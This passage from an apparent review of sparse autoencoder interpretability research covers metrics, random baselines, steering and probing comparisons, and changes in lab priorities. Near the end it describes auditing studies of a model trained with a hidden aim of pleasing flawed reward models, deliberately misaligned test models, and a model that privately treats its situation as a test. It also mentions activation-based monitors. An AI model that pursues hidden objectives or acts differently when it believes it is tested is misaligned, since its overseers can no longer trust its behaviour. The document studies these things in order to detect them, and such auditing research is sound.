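| Dictionary for a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The difference in board reconstruction is very large. The difference in Othello coverage is smaller, probably because Othello's properties are more common. At most 32 of the 768 chess properties can hold at once, but up to half of Othello's 128 can, so a unit that fires often will match some of them by chance.

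Coverage and board reconstruction can also disagree when a dictionary splits a concept among several units, as the toy dictionaries show. For "mammal", "pig" and "car", the faithful dictionary has a coverage of 1. The absorbed dictionary has 0.89, because neither A nor B alone scores above 0.67 on "mammal". Board reconstruction would give both dictionaries a perfect score, since A and B each indicate "mammal" with perfect precision and one of them fires for every mammal. A chess dictionary with a reconstruction of 0.85 and a coverage of 0.48 may likewise represent most of the board, but divide "knight on f3" among several units that each fire in particular positions.

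Metrics need controls even when the correct answers are known. Shi and colleagues report that board reconstruction scored 0.52 in the chess model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Many pieces are still on their starting squares, and when the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01. Probes on a random network also scored 0.89 for whether a player may still castle, which a classifier can largely predict from the move number.

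### Editing names and changing pictures

Makelov and colleagues tested dictionaries by using them to edit names in GPT-2 small, where the correct effect of each edit is known. Dictionaries trained on prompts from the task did much better than a frozen-decoder baseline, which was trained on the same prompts but with its directions fixed at random values. Shi and colleagues cite this as a test that separates learned directions from random ones.

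But dictionaries trained on general text, the kind most researchers use, did no better than the frozen ones. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because the frozen dictionaries had an encoder trained specifically on the task. Still, random directions plus some task-specific training gave as much control as directions learned from ordinary text. The test can detect learned directions, but it gave no clear evidence that the general dictionaries had useful ones for this task.

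In vision, Klotz and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with an untrained TopK dictionary and with random activations. The score for how well units match human annotations was much lower for both baselines than for the trained dictionaries. The perturbation score, which measures whether the matched units respond to an edit that changes one attribute of a picture, was close to zero for both.

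Three metrics from earlier work were worse at telling trained dictionaries from untrained ones. The monosemanticity score, which measures how alike the images that most strongly activate a unit are, barely differed between the two. A second score, based on how well units predict labelled attributes, separated them on everyday scenes but not on birds. A third, which measures whether images that are close together in the original activations stay close together in the unit activations, was higher for the *untrained* dictionary. That may be because random projections tend to preserve distances, even though they haven't learned any concepts.

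These checks are easier than the frozen-dictionary ones because no part of the untrained dictionary had learned anything. Also, the first two metrics were designed to score individual units, but Klotz and colleagues averaged those scores to get one for the whole dictionary.

### What the more demanding tests have in common

In the chess, name-editing and annotation tests, researchers decide what counts as correct before they look at the units. In automated interpretability, the explainer instead describes whatever the unit responds to, so a unit for a single token can score as well as one for a complex idea.

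Fixing the answer in advance doesn't always prevent random units from scoring well. Sparse probing fixes it too, yet a frozen decoder came within 0.03 of full training. The concepts that sparse probing tests, such as the language of a text, show up in many individual words, and with 73,728 units to choose from, some will fit by chance. Chess positions are harder because the model has to combine many moves to determine them, and because a dictionary must get hundreds of properties right at once. The perturbation test is harder because it gives no credit to units that merely correlate with an attribute.

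The name-editing test limits how many units an edit can change. RAVEL also requires a precise change in behaviour, but its masks can use thousands of units. With that many, a dictionary's inaccurate directions may still combine to produce the right change, which could explain why the soft-frozen decoder did so well.

These results are not enough to conclude that the tests can certify a dictionary. The chess study randomised the network and the vision study used an untrained dictionary, so neither shows how a soft-frozen dictionary would score. Only the name-editing test used a baseline like those of Korznikov and colleagues, and its results were mixed. Beating a random baseline is also weak evidence of quality, since even the absorbed toy dictionary would do so on chess-style board reconstruction.

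For a new dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data and reporting the gap on each metric separately, with several seeds if possible. The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for claims about when units fire, and the frozen decoder is the most informative for claims about the directions they write. If researchers say that a unit reveals something the network has learned, they should also train a dictionary on a random version of that network and check whether the same kind of unit appears.

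## Do high scores predict that the units will be useful?

For a task such as detecting harmful requests or changing how a model writes, we can ask whether dictionaries with better scores work better, and whether any dictionary works better than a simpler method. The answers can differ, because a score could rank dictionaries perfectly by how well they detect harmful requests even if an ordinary classifier detected them better than the best dictionary.

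### Ninety dictionaries and one task

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dictionaries with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. The team trained 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 units each, using five designs and six L0 values on each of three language models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored interpretability with SAEBench's procedure.

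To measure steering, they sampled 100 described units from each dictionary and added each unit's direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. They tried six strengths, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean:

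steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an excellent answer unrelated to the concept scores 0.

The researchers then checked, for every pair of dictionaries, whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs on which two scores agree minus the share on which they disagree. It was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

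| L0 (approximate) | Correlation, sampled units | Correlation, units selected for their effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 dictionaries | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The link was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, but each L0 row has only 15 dictionaries, and the average of the six correlations for sampled units, 0.17, is not clearly different from zero. Each row also mixes three language models. Someone choosing a dictionary usually has one model and a rough L0 in mind. The study has only five dictionaries for each such combination, which is too few to conclude much.

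### Selecting units by their effect

Many units hardly steer at all, so Wang and colleagues looked for a way to pick the ones that do. They amplified each unit and measured the change in

C = −log(probability of the most likely next token)

If amplifying a unit raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, C falls from 0.69 to 0.22. They ranked units by the size of the change in either direction, steered with several groups from the ranking and kept the best group for each dictionary. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Keeping the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain, but probably not enough to explain a doubling.

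The paper's abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the best earlier selection rule. That number is the difference between two percentage gains, each measured against unselected units. The new rule's scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the earlier rule's on the three models.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective units, interpretability is "at best irrelevant". The comparison doesn't quite show this, because the interpretability score still described the whole dictionary, while the steering score now came from a small selected group. The selected units might have been more or less interpretable than the rest.

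Evidence about single units also suggests that high scores are weak predictors of usefulness. Jedryszek and Crook steered units from dictionaries for Pythia-70M and found a rank correlation of only 0.06 between a unit's interpretability score and its steering success. With their penalty on large weights, the correlation rose to 0.14, which still accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks.

A weak link makes sense because a description summarises what makes a unit fire, while steering depends on what later layers do with the unit's direction. Preliminary work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) fits this explanation. They report that a unit's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

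### Detecting concepts that already have labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries with simpler methods under conditions chosen to favour dictionaries. They trained classifiers to detect concepts when labelled examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data.

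Dictionary units should have an advantage over raw activations when labelled data is scarce. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 units, one of which fires exactly when the concept is present, while each of the others fires on a random half of texts. With 20 labelled texts, the chance that some wrong unit also matches every label is about 6%, so 20 examples would usually be enough to find the right unit. A classifier that reads the raw activations has to set thousands of weights from the same 20 examples.

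Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage from using classifiers built on SAE units. These classifiers beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but that is weak evidence, since two equally good methods would each win about half the time. The more useful test was whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary methods improved the overall result, and the researchers could not design a combination that did so consistently.

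SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations, finding badly labelled data and classifying whole passages, until simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who say they had wanted SAEs to win, describe a pattern in which they were "initially tricked by promising results" and the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

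Newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but in the same post the researchers caution that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also required little compute. This test is more practical than most, because a safety filter must work on requests unlike those its designers collected.

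None of this shows that the units fail to match features. If a concept is spread over many features, even a perfect dictionary would need many units to detect it, while a probe can combine the raw activations directly. But 20 labels should be enough to find a matching unit and usually aren't, so most likely many of the tested concepts have no unit of their own.

### Steering and detection against simple baselines

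Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods at both detecting and steering towards concepts. A language model wrote answers that included a given concept and answers that did not, which supplied labelled examples. One of the simplest methods needs only two averages:

difference-in-means direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

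In the toy layer of dogs, pigs and cars, the average mammal is m + 0.5p and the average car is c, so the direction for "mammal" is their difference, m + 0.5p − c. The dot product with this direction is 1 for a dog, 1.5 for a pig and −1 for a car. The direction therefore detects every mammal without a dictionary, which no single unit in the absorbed dictionary does.

In *AxBench*, difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

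Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. The SAE results also depended on Neuronpedia's descriptions of the units. If a description was wrong, the benchmark used the wrong unit for steering, and the failure counted against the SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen address this problem in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a partial rebuttal. They labelled units in dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. Their procedure was:

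1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a unit fires, and predict a tag when the share passes a threshold.
2. Score each pairing of a unit and a tag by a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and units with little effect on the output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs.

They also chose a steering strength for each unit separately, whereas *AxBench* used one for all. On several forums, the scores were about as high as those *AxBench* reported for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. Prompting still did better overall. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so less fluent or less relevant answers accounted for much of the remaining deficit. The researchers call steering "controlled damage" and think it is unsuitable for most products.

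The LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts, not the new ones, so the match with it is less impressive than it sounds. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that single-topic tags such as "baseball" are easier to steer towards. A test on the 50 best pairs also doesn't show that a dictionary could handle a concept somebody requested.

Better selection did matter, since the selected units steered better than random ones even when both kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions. Removing the requirement that a unit affect the output made only a modest difference, whereas Wang and colleagues got large gains from a similar requirement. Their different starting points may explain this, as Wang and colleagues started from randomly sampled units, while Jørgensen and Hansen had already chosen units that closely tracked a topic.

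Poor labels partly explain the poor result in *AxBench*, but fixing them requires thousands of posts that people have already tagged.

### Finding what nobody has named

In the comparisons above, every method starts with a known concept. Computing a difference in means, for example, requires texts already sorted into two groups. A dictionary needs no labels, and its defenders argue that its purpose is to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. Losing to a linear probe on harmful intent is not evidence that a dictionary is useless for that purpose.

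The argument is sound, but unexpected findings are harder to score because there is no known correct answer to check them against. One solution is to train a model with a known property and hide that property from the investigators. In Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*, one group trained a model to please the reward models that score answers during training, even where those models make mistakes. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing about this aim. After an open-ended search, they received one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had learned and had to explain its root cause.

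Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, with tools that included SAEs. This is evidence that units can help with discovery, but it doesn't show how much they helped. The teams could also question the model and search its training data, and a plain semantic search of the data was a strong baseline. A clearer test would compare matched teams with and without the dictionary, give them otherwise identical materials, and count false leads as well as successes.

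Other researchers use dictionaries to explore collections of text. Jiang and colleagues passed several chatbots' answers through an open model, compared which units fired, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. HypotheSAEs is a method for finding properties that might explain a label, such as what the popular headlines in a dataset have in common. These findings are easier to check because researchers can test a proposed property on texts that weren't used to find it, even if the unit doesn't match any feature of the network.

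The strongest recent result on discovery comes from a method that uses written descriptions of activations instead of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also pointed to cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

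Checking these descriptions is essential because training rewards them for helping to rebuild the activation, so a fluent description can still be false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, makes this objection to using such descriptions for monitoring. The benchmark result therefore supports the wider claim that activations can reveal things nobody has named, but it isn't evidence for learned units in particular.

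### Changes of priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its basic research on SAEs after getting negative results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on test tasks. It recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and designing new ones only if those fail. It still lists SAEs among the ways to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour.

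Anthropic, whose researchers wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

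Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Some of the reasons for the shift towards translation have little to do with dictionaries. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text, and recent misbehaviour by AI systems needs to be investigated now. Because the shift is partly a response to this urgency, it doesn't show that full explanation is impossible.

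By contrast, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the individual neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argues that researchers can therefore study networks directly, and he is more hopeful about explaining them than he used to be. If this is right, neurons are another simple alternative to a dictionary, and they also need no labels.

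### Useful without understanding, and the reverse

Success at a task is not sufficient for understanding how a model represents a concept. Prompting steers a model better than any unit in these tests, yet it reveals nothing about the representation. Difference-in-means does use the activations, but the toy direction m + 0.5p − c is a mixture of the features m, p and c, not a feature of the network. Adding it to a car gives m + 0.5p, something between a dog and a pig. The direction separates mammals from cars perfectly, but a researcher would be wrong to take it for the network's representation of a mammal.

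Faithfulness isn't necessary for usefulness either. The faithful dictionary's mammal unit also detects every mammal, so it only ties with the two averages on this task. A dictionary could match every feature in a network and still offer no advantage wherever a simple method already works. Some knowledge also has no foreseeable use. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world.

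This defence has limits. Newton's theory made precise predictions that astronomers could check long before it had practical uses, and a dictionary without a use still needs a test that it could fail. A task can serve as that test if understanding the network ought to affect the results. Kantamneni and colleagues chose scarce and shifted data for that reason, so their negative result is more damaging than a loss to prompting. Shi and colleagues conclude that learned features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. Researchers working in one of those settings still have to compare the dictionary with the simple method, because none of the scores in the earlier sections can predict which will perform better.
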